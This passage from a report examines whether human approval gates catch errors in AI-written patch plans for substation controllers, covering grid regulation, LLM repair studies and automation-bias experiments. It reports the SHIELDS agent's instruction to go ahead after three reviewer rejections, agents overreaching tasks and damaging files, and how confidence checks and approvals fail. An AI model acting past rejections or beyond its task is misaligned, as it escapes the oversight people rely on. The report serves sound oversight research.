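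AISA's emergency firewall rule probably also needs authorisation, since it changes who can reach the controller. NERC's drafters deliberately set no deadline for authorising a change under CIP-010-5. They did not want to penalise a utility for an urgent change that keeps the grid reliable when there is no time to ask, but they still expect somebody to authorise it afterwards. If that person refuses, the utility can remove the rule, but it will already have affected access to the controller for some time. Agreeing a short list of pre-approved actions with the control room avoids this problem.

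### What IEC 62443 and NIST add

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 2-3, on patch management, is a technical report from 2015, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It distinguishes between "approved" and "authorised" patches. A patch is "approved" when the product's supplier has tested it and found it compatible. It is "authorised" when the plant's owner has accepted it for the plant's equipment, normally after an internal test. A program that installs a patch because the supplier's file lists it as "approved" skips the owner's decision.

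Part 2-1, revised in 2024, sets requirements for an owner's security programme, including change control and patching. A plant has to meet them if it seeks certification or if a customer, insurer or regulator requires it.

The guide NIST SP 800-82 (Stouffer and colleagues, third revision, 2023) adapts the US government's general catalogue of security controls to OT. One control in that catalogue, CM-3, requires an organisation to review proposed changes and approve or reject them after considering their effect on security. For systems that NIST's scale rates as moderate or high impact, the organisation must also test changes before completing them. For high-impact systems, an automated mechanism must block each change until the designated approvals arrive.

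That mechanism is effectively an approval gate. Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their own systems, with some room to tailor it, while a private utility can treat it as advice. The control lets the organisation decide who approves a change and doesn't require it to check that the approver understands the change.

### The nine-agency principles

The most direct official advice on AI in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other security agencies from seven countries. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's responses. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT environments.

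If an AI system only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting them through the plant's existing change management process. A recommended firmware update would then go to the same engineer and control room as any other update. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since a problem can grow before the operators notice it. If AI changes the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, independent sensor readings or other points where a person can intervene.

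The guidance does not quite require a person to be involved before AISA runs the script that restarts the controller. It uses the word "limit", which is weaker than "prohibit", and software can let a person intervene without waiting for them to do so. Involving a person before the script runs is still the cautious reading, because AISA both recommends the plan and runs the script.

All of this is voluntary, according to the disclaimer, and the document gives no figures for how well reviewers perform. CISA and its partners list error detection as a benefit of human involvement, but warn that people can rely too heavily on AI and lose their manual skills. Their fictional example, a program that predicts generator failures, has targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but none for how many of the program's mistakes staff should catch. A plant that copied the example for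 its patching software would know whether the software saved money, but not how well its reviewers caught errors.

### Does the EU AI Act apply to patching software?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists such systems, including those intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A substation is part of the electricity supply, so whether Article 14 applies to a program that patches its controllers depends on whether that program is a safety component.

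Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Its examples of safety components are fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure. AISA exists to find and fix security flaws, so it appears not to be a safety component.

A court would probably follow Recital 55 of the Act, which explicitly excludes cybersecurity components from the category of safety components. There is still a reasonable argument for the opposite reading, because a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. Article 3's definition of a safety component includes components whose malfunction endangers people or property, and software that restarts a chlorine dosing controller at the wrong moment could do that.

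The word "solely" is the more practical difficulty. If a vendor sells one AI system that both patches controllers and adjusts the pressure in a water network, the exclusion no longer clearly applies. An owner should check the vendor's stated purpose for the product, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. AI built into machinery or other regulated products can also become high-risk through a separate route, under EU product-safety law.

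Even if Article 14 applied, it would not always require a person to approve each change beforehand. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking), override its output and stop it. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. But oversight must also match the risk and the system's autonomy. Stopping the system is little help once an update has erased half of a controller's memory, so prior approval would be the sensible way to meet Article 14 for firmware.

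The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems. An owner whose software might qualify should check the current consolidated text for the start date.

### Who is accountable for a machine-written plan?

Under the grid rules, the utility is responsible for compliance even when a software vendor's program wrote the plan. Each requirement applies to a "Responsible Entity", which NERC defines as the registered company that has to implement the requirement and comply with it. Nothing in CIP-007 or CIP-010 transfers that duty to the vendor. If the program makes a change that nobody authorised, ReliabilityFirst expects the utility to report its own violation immediately.

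CIP-010-5 requires utilities to check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, but only on high-impact systems and some associated equipment. A medium-impact substation could run the wrong firmware for much longer without the utility finding out or breaking that rule.

The EU's NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law, requires senior managers to approve and oversee their company's security measures, and they can be held liable for violations. A European utility's board therefore has a reason to know which changes its software is allowed to make, even if the AI Act does not apply.

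A utility can recover some of its losses from a vendor if the contract allows it. CISA and its partners write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise owners to define everyone's responsibilities in advance and to require vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give bad advice. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from any ordinary user or machine. Otherwise, an investigator who finds an engineer's account in the log can't tell whether the engineer wrote the script or only approved it.

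The reviewer's approval can meet one requirement and still leave the utility in breach of another. Suppose the expert approves AISA's plan for CVE-2024-21302 at the 345-kilovolt substation. The plan fixes the wrong thing, but the utility has authorised the firmware change, so it has probably met that part of CIP-010. If the substation has Windows machines that CIP-007 covers, the utility must also install Microsoft's update on them or write a mitigation plan within the time allowed. Nobody is likely to do either, because AISA has marked the flaw as resolved. An auditor would then find a signed approval for a firmware patch that the flaw did not require, but no record of Microsoft's update.

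## What can be wrong with an automated remediation plan, and how often?

A plan can have every required approval and still damage the plant. For the substation controller, the possible errors fall into seven groups. The table gives an invented example of each and the evidence that would expose it.

| Error | Example at the substation | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong device or flaw | The plan updates the controller, but the flaw is in the radio modem beside it | The public record and the manufacturer's advisory, next to the model and version that the device itself reports |
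| Incompatible firmware | The new version drops the old protocol that the control centre uses to poll the site | The manufacturer's compatibility list and a bench test with the same protocol and hardware revision |
| Missed dependency | A neighbouring substation gets its breaker positions through this controller and loses them during the restart | Several weeks of recorded network traffic and a call to the control room |
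| Unsafe order or timing | The script restarts the controller while the town's other supply line is out for repair | The script itself, next to that day's outage schedule |
| A fix that leaves the flaw open | A firewall rule blocks attacks from the network, but the vulnerable service still answers on a maintenance modem | An attempt to reach the service by every route |
| Changed control behaviour | The new firmware resets a delay from 2 seconds to 5, so the switch to a backup line comes late | A comparison of the old and new outputs, scan by scan, for the same inputs |
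| No workable rollback | The new firmware converts the settings to a format that the old version cannot read | A timed return to the old version on a spare controller |

A reviewer can find some of these errors by reading. Checking the public CVE record would have exposed the mistaken CVE in AISA's example, and the reviewer can check the order of the steps in the script. Incompatible firmware, changed behaviour and a failed rollback usually show up only in tests on a spare controller. To find missed dependencies, such as the neighbouring substation, the reviewer has to inspect the network or ask people, because the plan won't list them.

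Changed behaviour is hard to check in an old plant because the source code of the control program may be gone. *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) points out that logs of the controller's inputs and outputs often survive, and uses a language model to reconstruct the program from them. A reviewer could more simply feed the recorded inputs to the old and new firmware on a test bench and compare the outputs. But this comparison covers only situations in the logs, so if the substation has not had a serious fault since logging began, it does not show how the controller would respond to one.

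### 350 plans for ordinary computers

The most detailed error rates come from office and server computers. In *A Zero-Touch Vulnerability Remediation Framework*, Hsieh, Cheng and Wang (2026) describe a system they built. It scans a company's network, looks up each flaw in a database of advisories, has a language model write a fix, and installs some of the fixes without human approval. They tested it on 350 flaws from one company, about half on Linux machines and most of the others on Windows.

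Two experts compared each plan with the fix that the company's own security team had used. A plan counted as correct if it chose the right type of action, the right software component and a suitable version, and included every critical step. Working from the scan report alone, five OpenAI models got between 45% and 60% of the plans right. With better instructions and the advisories, they got 77% to 83% right. The best model, gpt-4o-mini, got 82.6% right and about 61 plans wrong. These models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

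Much of the accuracy came from finding the right document. A simple program that copied the fix from the retrieved advisories, without using a language model, was right for 78% of a sample of 50 flaws.

The best model's accuracy also depended on the kind of fix. It was right for 89% of package upgrades, 71% of network-level mitigations and 54% of workarounds. The last two figures come from only about 28 and 24 cases, but they are the most relevant for a substation, because a utility that can't install new firmware relies on network changes and workarounds. Controllers also have nothing like the package manager that makes upgrades on Linux so predictable.

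Hsieh and colleagues sorted the wrong plans by cause:

- In 40%, the database had no relevant entry, typically because the flaw was less than two days old.
- In 25%, the version was wrong for the machine, such as a patch for one variety of Linux on a machine running another.
- In 20%, a step was missing. A plan might update a software library but not restart the service that uses it, so the service keeps running the vulnerable copy.
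- In 15%, the model invented something, such as a package or a CVE number.

The experts judged the information about the software in each plan, so a plan that restarted a database in the middle of the payroll run could still count as correct. The 17.4% error rate covers wrong flaws, wrong versions and incomplete fixes, but it does not measure how often a plan misses a dependency, runs at a bad time, changes how equipment behaves or has no way to undo its changes.

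### Does the confidence score find the bad plans?

Before the system acts on a plan, a second language model, gpt-4o, helps to check it. The check produces four yes-or-no answers, which count as 1 or 0 in a confidence score:

score = 0.3 × version + 0.4 × evidence + 0.2 × action + 0.1 × format

The version check passes if the proposed patch version appears in the database, and the evidence check passes if the plan's reasoning closely resembles the retrieved advisories. The type of action must be on an allowed list, and the plan's file must have the correct format. The system automatically installs a plan that scores at least 0.85, unless it has a format error. Plans that score from 0.60 up to 0.85 go to a human reviewer, and those that score lower go to an analyst who handles the case by hand.

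| What fails | Score | Where the plan goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | Automatic installation |
| Format | 0.9 | Reviewer |
| Action | 0.8 | Reviewer |
| Version | 0.7 | Reviewer |
| Evidence | 0.6 | Reviewer |
| Two or more answers | 0.7 or less | Usually an analyst |

Only a plan that passes all four checks can run by itself, so the score works as a checklist, not as an estimate of the probability that the plan is right. Hsieh and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold of at least 0.95 for SCADA systems, but with this formula that would change nothing. The only possible score between 0.85 and 0.95 is 0.9, which means the plan has a format error, and the system already excludes such plans. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would have a bad effect, because it would admit plans whose type of action is not on the allowed list.

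With the second model, the share of plans containing a false claim fell from 14.6% to 7.8%, and the share with a wrong version fell from 8.9% to 3.2%. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points.

The version and evidence checks, which make up most of the score, test whether a plan agrees with the database. They can therefore fail a correct plan for a new flaw because the database has nothing like it yet, or pass a plan that puts a familiar patch on the wrong machine. The second error seems to have happened in the study, where seven of the 122 plans that qualified for automatic installation had a version that did not match the software on the target machine. A separate comparison with the inventory stopped those seven, and company policy blocked another 18.

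Hsieh and colleagues do not report how many plans were wrong at each level of confidence, which would test the score directly. A rough calculation suggests that the score is still useful. If the seven mismatches were the only wrong plans among the 122 high-confidence ones, about 54 of the other 228 were wrong, and the error rates would be 6% for the high-confidence plans and 24% for the rest. An audit of the 122 found five more plans with poor but harmless choices, such as a newer version than necessary, and it may have missed some.

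The score therefore seems to pick out unusual plans, which are more often wrong. It does little to catch a wrong plan that looks ordinary, because the database has no information about the site. Better checks for a substation would compare the plan with the site, for example by requiring a successful rollback on a spare device with the same settings.

The remaining 97 plans ran in a four-week pilot on 42 machines. Four plans triggered a rollback, three because a health check timed out and one because of a software conflict. There were no outages, but with only 97 changes, the true outage rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The automatic changes were also limited to staging machines and containers. An installation counted as successful if the script finished without an error, the machine passed a health check within ten minutes and a new scan no longer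 found the flaw. A controller that fails only under the evening load would meet all three criteria if tested in the morning.

### SHIELDS and the passing scan

*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on hardening, which means changing an operating system's settings to make attacks harder. The agents had to bring three Linux virtual machines into line with a US military security checklist. Each machine had a different number of failed checklist items, and the study ran the agents with six language models, one at a time.

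SHIELDS fixed up to 73% of the items (110 of 150), on the largest machine with the model gpt-oss-120b. On the smallest machine, the same model fixed 4 of 13, and the weakest model fixed 1 of 13. Some of the unfixed items are not errors, because SHIELDS is designed to leave some dangerous changes, such as those to disk partitions, to people.

Not all of the fixed items are good fixes either. Hamara and colleagues counted an item as fixed if a new scan of that one setting passed. Suppose the checklist requires a SCADA server to switch off an old file-transfer service. Switching it off passes the scan, even if the substation controllers use it to deliver their fault records. Another agent checks that critical services are still running, but its instructions name general services such as remote login and the firewall. Hamara and colleagues leave it to future work to review changes against the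 software that a machine is meant to run.

SHIELDS also uses two AI agents as reviewers, and according to the main text, both must approve a plan before it runs. But the agent that makes the changes is instructed to go ahead with its best plan after three rejections, so a plan could run without the reviewers' approval. This does little harm on a virtual machine that the team resets before each experiment. An owner who adapted the code for a plant would have to remove that instruction, and would find it only by reading the prompts.

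### Repairs that pass a test

Automatic repair of ordinary software has improved greatly. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier finding that traditional repair tools fully fixed fewer than 10% of real flaws. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a research review, reports a 79.5% success rate for SAN2PATCH, a newer system that uses a language model. The review also warns that such tests depend heavily on benchmarks and open-source code, so they are weak evidence about production systems.

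A high success rate also means little unless the reader knows what counted as success. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) uses a strict criterion. The patched program must build, survive ten runs of each known attack without a crash caused by the flaw, pass its existing tests, and pass the test the developers wrote for their own fix. The attack runs show whether the patch closes the flaw, and the tests show whether the software still works.

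*Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) describes a program that automatically transplants known fixes into the compiled firmware of cheap internet-connected devices, without an AI writing the code. The program patched 76% of the targeted flaws in a benchmark and 96% in a set of 30 real firmware images. The devices ran Linux, unlike many controllers, and did not control an industrial process.

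Most tests of AI on control programs involve writing new programs rather than repairing existing ones. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 tasks in Structured Text, a standard PLC language. They ran each program beside a reference program and compared the outputs after every scan. Across four ways of using the models, 84% of the programs compiled into runnable code, but only 72% matched the reference on every scan.

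A test that checks only the final scan can miss temporary errors. In one of the failures, a program had to shift a row of four bits along by one place, but it copied the new value into all four. The outputs were wrong for two scans, then correct again after a reset command cleared the row. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of 157 programs with faulty behaviour. At a substation, two wrong scans might last a few milliseconds, and a breaker would probably not react. But if the wrong value went into a latch, which holds a command until something clears it, the error would persist.

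In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected AI-written programs to simulated equipment. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then lifts. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though the program gave every command in the right order.

GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs shared equipment. Kim and colleagues also looked at just the programs that passed an entry check on their format and connections. Depending on the model, 31% to 88% of the cases run with these programs failed the task or broke a safety rule. These failure rates are high partly because the entry check is easy to pass and each model had one attempt, with no tools or feedback. The tasks came from factory handling equipment, and nobody has compared the simulation with measurements from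 real machines.

Adding verification did not consistently help. In one case, an AI system wrote a program and the properties used to check it. Both required a receiving device to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go. In the simulated plant, the device could confirm this only after the gripper let go, so the program passed its checks and then waited forever. The zero-touch system could fail similarly because its second model reads the same advisories as the first. If an advisory lists the wrong version, both models can repeat the error.

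A security repair is more like editing existing code than writing new code. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) tested a language model on changes to existing programs for robot arms. On edits that required rewriting a whole sequence of logic, the model was right about 77% to 83% of the time.

None of these rates is a good estimate for a small security patch to a controller, because a patch that only limits one value, like most ICSPatch patches, offers far fewer chances for error than a whole new program. The experiments are more useful as a guide to what evidence to request. For a patch to the substation's control program, the reviewer should see evidence that the known attack fails, that the patch doesn't change the outputs for normal inputs at any scan, and that the simulated breakers behave properly when one of them is slow.

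### When the advisory is wrong

Even a plan that follows the manufacturer's information exactly can be wrong, as the mistaken release notes for Zhou and colleagues' Rockwell controller showed. Dragos (2026) reports that 15% of the vulnerabilities it assessed in 2025 had incorrect CVSS data. Of those, 64% were more severe than the published score indicated and 31% were less severe. A Dragos press release gives 25% for vulnerabilities from two US government sources, ICS-CERT's industrial advisories and the National Vulnerability Database. The two figures may cover different sets of vulnerabilities.

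Missing advice affects the remediation plan itself, whereas an incorrect score mainly affects how soon the utility acts. Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* reports that 25% of advisories had neither a patch nor any mitigation, and the company says it had to supply mitigations for 52%. Dragos sells this kind of advice, so it has a commercial interest in the gap. Advice was also missing in the previous year's review, in which, according to TechTarget, 57% of advisories offered a patch but no mitigation for owners who could not install it yet.

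When an advisory gives no remedy, the model in a system like the zero-touch one has to propose its own workaround, and workarounds were its weakest category. A reviewer should therefore check which document each step came from, and treat any step without a source as the model's own proposal.

These figures do not measure how often a manufacturer's patch breaks a controller or fails to fix the flaw. A utility could start to measure this by recording each failed bench test and sharing the results with other owners of the same controller model.

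### Hatch and CrowdStrike

In March 2008, a software update on one computer shut down a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia for 48 hours. Brian Krebs described the incident in the Washington Post that June. The computer was on the plant's business network, where it collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. When an engineer installed the update and restarted the computer, the software reset the matching data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel, and they shut the reactor down as designed.

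This was a missed dependency, and a reviewer could have found it. The plant's technicians knew that data flowed both ways between the two networks, but the engineer did not know that the software synchronised them or that a restart on one side would reset the other. Testing the update on a separate computer would probably have shown nothing wrong. Asking the control system's staff, or checking what the software sent across the network, would have been more likely to reveal the problem. But if the need for approval depended on the updated device's rating, the update might never have reached a reviewer, because a data-collecting computer on the business network looks unimportant.

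The CrowdStrike outage was harder for a customer to prevent. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a small file of new detection rules, and Microsoft later estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, traced the crashes to one of the new rules, which used a 21st input value when the software on the machines supplied only 20. The software therefore read past the end of the list. Earlier rules of this type had worked because they ignored the 21st value. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

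CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair machines that had already crashed. Many would not start normally, so technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. A plant with Windows operator screens at unstaffed sites could have to send a technician to each site.

Reviewers at customers' sites had no chance to see the fault because the rule files arrived automatically, even at companies that had chosen to delay new versions of the software. Someone at CrowdStrike who read the file would probably have missed the fault too, since it was a mismatch between the file and the installed software. Loading the file on a single test machine with the same software would have crashed the machine. A plant can run that test only if its supplier lets it delay the update.

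## Do expert reviewers catch the errors?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether expert reviewers catch the errors in automated fixes. Such a test would give OT engineers machine-written remediation plans, some with planted errors, and count how many of the faulty plans they stopped. Evidence is limited even in office security, where *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there is little research on how confidence scores and similar cues change security analysts' decisions.

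The closest substitute is a series of laboratory experiments in which engineering students supervise a simulated process while an automated aid sometimes misdiagnoses a fault. The simulation behaves a little like a plant, but the students judge a short diagnosis rather than a firmware plan. The next closest are experiments on programmers who check AI-written code, which resembles a remediation script, though nothing physical depends on it. Tests of people approving an AI agent's commands are less similar because each decision takes seconds and the people often have no stake in the result. Studies of doctors who get advice from AI involve real experts but a very different task.

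### A diagnostic aid that is sometimes wrong

The process-control experiments come from the Berlin Institute of Technology and use a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally keeps oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits automatically. When a valve or other part breaks, the participant has to identify the fault and order the right repair. An automated aid proposes a diagnosis, which the participant can check by opening tank levels, flow readings and graphs. The participant also has to attend to two smaller tasks at the same time.

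Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on this simulator in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second received only a diagnosis from the aid, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of actions to carry out by hand. For the fourth, the aid also carried out the repair once the student confirmed the plan, which is close to an approval gate. The experimenters warned all the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it.

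The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the students given the diagnosis alone, 43% followed it, compared with 50% of those given the list of actions and 36% of those given the automatic repair. In the unaided group, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The differences between the aided groups were too small to be meaningful, and they don't support the idea that people check advice better when they have to carry it out themselves. A plant can't assume that its engineers will catch more mistakes if its software only gives advice.

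Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the mistake slowed down.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the students had seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower.

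AISA's expert could open the public record for CVE-2024-21302 and still miss the word "Windows" in its title. A log of the documents a reviewer opened is therefore weak evidence that they checked properly. Asking the reviewer to type the name of the product given in the record would be a little better.

The aid was still useful overall. In the blocks where it was available, aided students diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. If the one wrong diagnosis counts the same as each of the 18 right ones, the aided students were right about 98% of the time. Equal weighting would be less appropriate if the one mistake stopped a turbine.

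### How consistent are the results?

Earlier experiments with versions of the same simulator gave very different rates. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested 24 people, comparing the effect of practising on wrong diagnoses with that of being warned that the aid could fail. Those who had practised checked the aid more thoroughly. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

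In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported a rate of 74% among 23 engineering students. Four in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked all the relevant readings. On the earlier faults, when the aid was right, students who later caught its mistake had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Incomplete checking explains most of these errors, but in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of the students who went wrong had checked everything.

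One laboratory ran all of these experiments. They are old, the participants were mostly in their twenties, and the aid was a conventional program rather than a language model. However, in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 20% of the students without earlier experience of a failure followed the wrong diagnosis, close to the earlier 21%. Outside process control, Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports a similar pattern in an air traffic control task. Compared with working unaided, people were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

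*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in a more realistic setting, a simulated formaldehyde plant. It had four groups of 23 people, mainly chemical engineering students, and one group had an AI decision support system. The experiment tested how operators respond to alarms, so it does not show how well people review plans either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The range from 20% to 74% on nearly the same task supports that, so a utility cannot assume that any one of these figures applies to its own reviewers.

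### Programmers and hidden defects

Code review is a more current comparison. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to build small features with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

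Participants readily noticed the defects that made the check fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate depended heavily on the particular error, ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different set of tasks could have produced a much higher or lower average.

Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for identifying missed defects. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of that difference is the time needed to fix a defect after finding it. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

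The passing check is similar to the evidence a reviewer gets with a remediation plan. A reviewer who sees that the new firmware passed its bench test may assume it is compatible, even if the bench had no radio link. A test report should therefore list what the test left out.

### Approving an agent's commands

The largest experiment had the lowest catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before running a command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

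Anthropic was comparing the testers with "auto mode", a program that reviews commands instead of the user, and it has an interest in the program looking good. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is a serious warning for a plant that requires approval of every step on 50 controllers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

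People did much better in an experiment with fewer requests and everyday consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those the task required.

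The description of an action strongly affected approval. In this group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. People recognised the post as harmful from the description alone. A reviewer who reads "restart controller 14" needs the harm explained, for example with a line saying that the control room will be unable to monitor the substation for six minutes.

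Many real approval requests give no such help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

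### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. This figure doesn't show that they are inattentive, because perfect reviewers would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless.

Suppose a plant's software writes 1,000 remediation plans, 20 of them (2%) harmful, and the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones. The reviewer then stops 12 harmful plans and lets eight through. The 60% is assumed, but it is close to the rate in Yan's experiment. The table compares this reviewer with four others.

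| Reviewer | Good plans approved | Harmful plans approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 980 | 20 | 100% |
| Catches 60%, refuses no good plans | 980 | 8 | 98.8% |
| Catches every harmful plan, refuses no good ones | 980 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Catches 60%, refuses 5% of good plans | 931 | 8 | 93.9% |
| Refuses one plan in ten at random | 882 | 18 | 90.0% |

The approval rates under perfect review and no review differ by only two percentage points. The reviewer who refuses plans at random has the lowest approval rate and would look the strictest in a monthly report, despite approving 18 of the 20 harmful plans.

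An approval rate is more informative alongside the plans' error rate. In the zero-touch study of office and server computers, 17.4% of the best model's plans were wrong. Reviewers who approved 97% of such plans would reject 30 in every thousand, so they would catch at most 30 of the 174 wrong ones, or about 17%. Nobody has a comparable error rate for controllers.

Approvals also don't reflect supervision that happens elsewhere. An engineer may tell the analyst by phone that a plan won't work, so that the formal request that arrives the next day is already corrected. Similarly, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase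 in interventions as small, so the interruptions may not make up for the lost approvals.

The same difficulty applies to figures on how often people use AI advice. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes how researchers worked in a security operations centre for over a year and built an AI companion that helps analysts deal with tickets. The analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. Most tickets at such a centre are of little interest, and the companion may have been right about them. The reuse rate would be worrying only if it stayed above 90% when the companion was wrong.

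One comparison from Anthropic suggests that people review whole plans more carefully than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, and nobody counted how many of the rejected plans were harmful. But the gap is consistent with the advice to ask for one approval of a complete script rather than one for every command.

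### Are experts less easily misled?

Expert reviewers probably catch the errors if they are judging something they know from their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at 13 studies that tested for automation bias. Four found none, and all four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Nine found some, but the evidence was much weaker in the three that also matched experts with familiar tasks. Many of the other six used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. This may be partly why Anthropic's testers did so badly.

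*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task in which an AI adviser was sometimes wrong. On the easy cases, the odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower for West Point participants than for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

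The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, found automation bias in both experts and novices. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives an example from medicine. Pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement.

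The most useful expertise for reviewing a controller fix is knowledge of the particular site. The engineer whose update shut down the Hatch reactor lacked that knowledge, and a firmware specialist from headquarters might also overlook a neighbouring substation that depends on the controller.

Many studies have tested more broadly whether people and AI do better together than apart. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI, and to reduce it where the AI was better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, cite this result as a warning about badly designed oversight.

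Later results are mixed. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised AI agents on websites designed to trick users, for example into accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

The meta-analysis applies only partly to an approval gate. In many of its experiments, the person and the AI answered the same question, such as whether an image showed a disease. A reviewer at a substation often has information that the program lacks, such as tomorrow's outage schedule, which favours combining the two. But a program compares firmware version numbers faster and more accurately than a reviewer does. It would make sense for software to do those comparisons and for the reviewer to focus on conditions at the site.

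### Practice on wrong advice

The best-supported way to help reviewers catch more errors is to let them experience the kind of mistake they are supposed to catch. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the others (20%), although the difference rests on only a few people.

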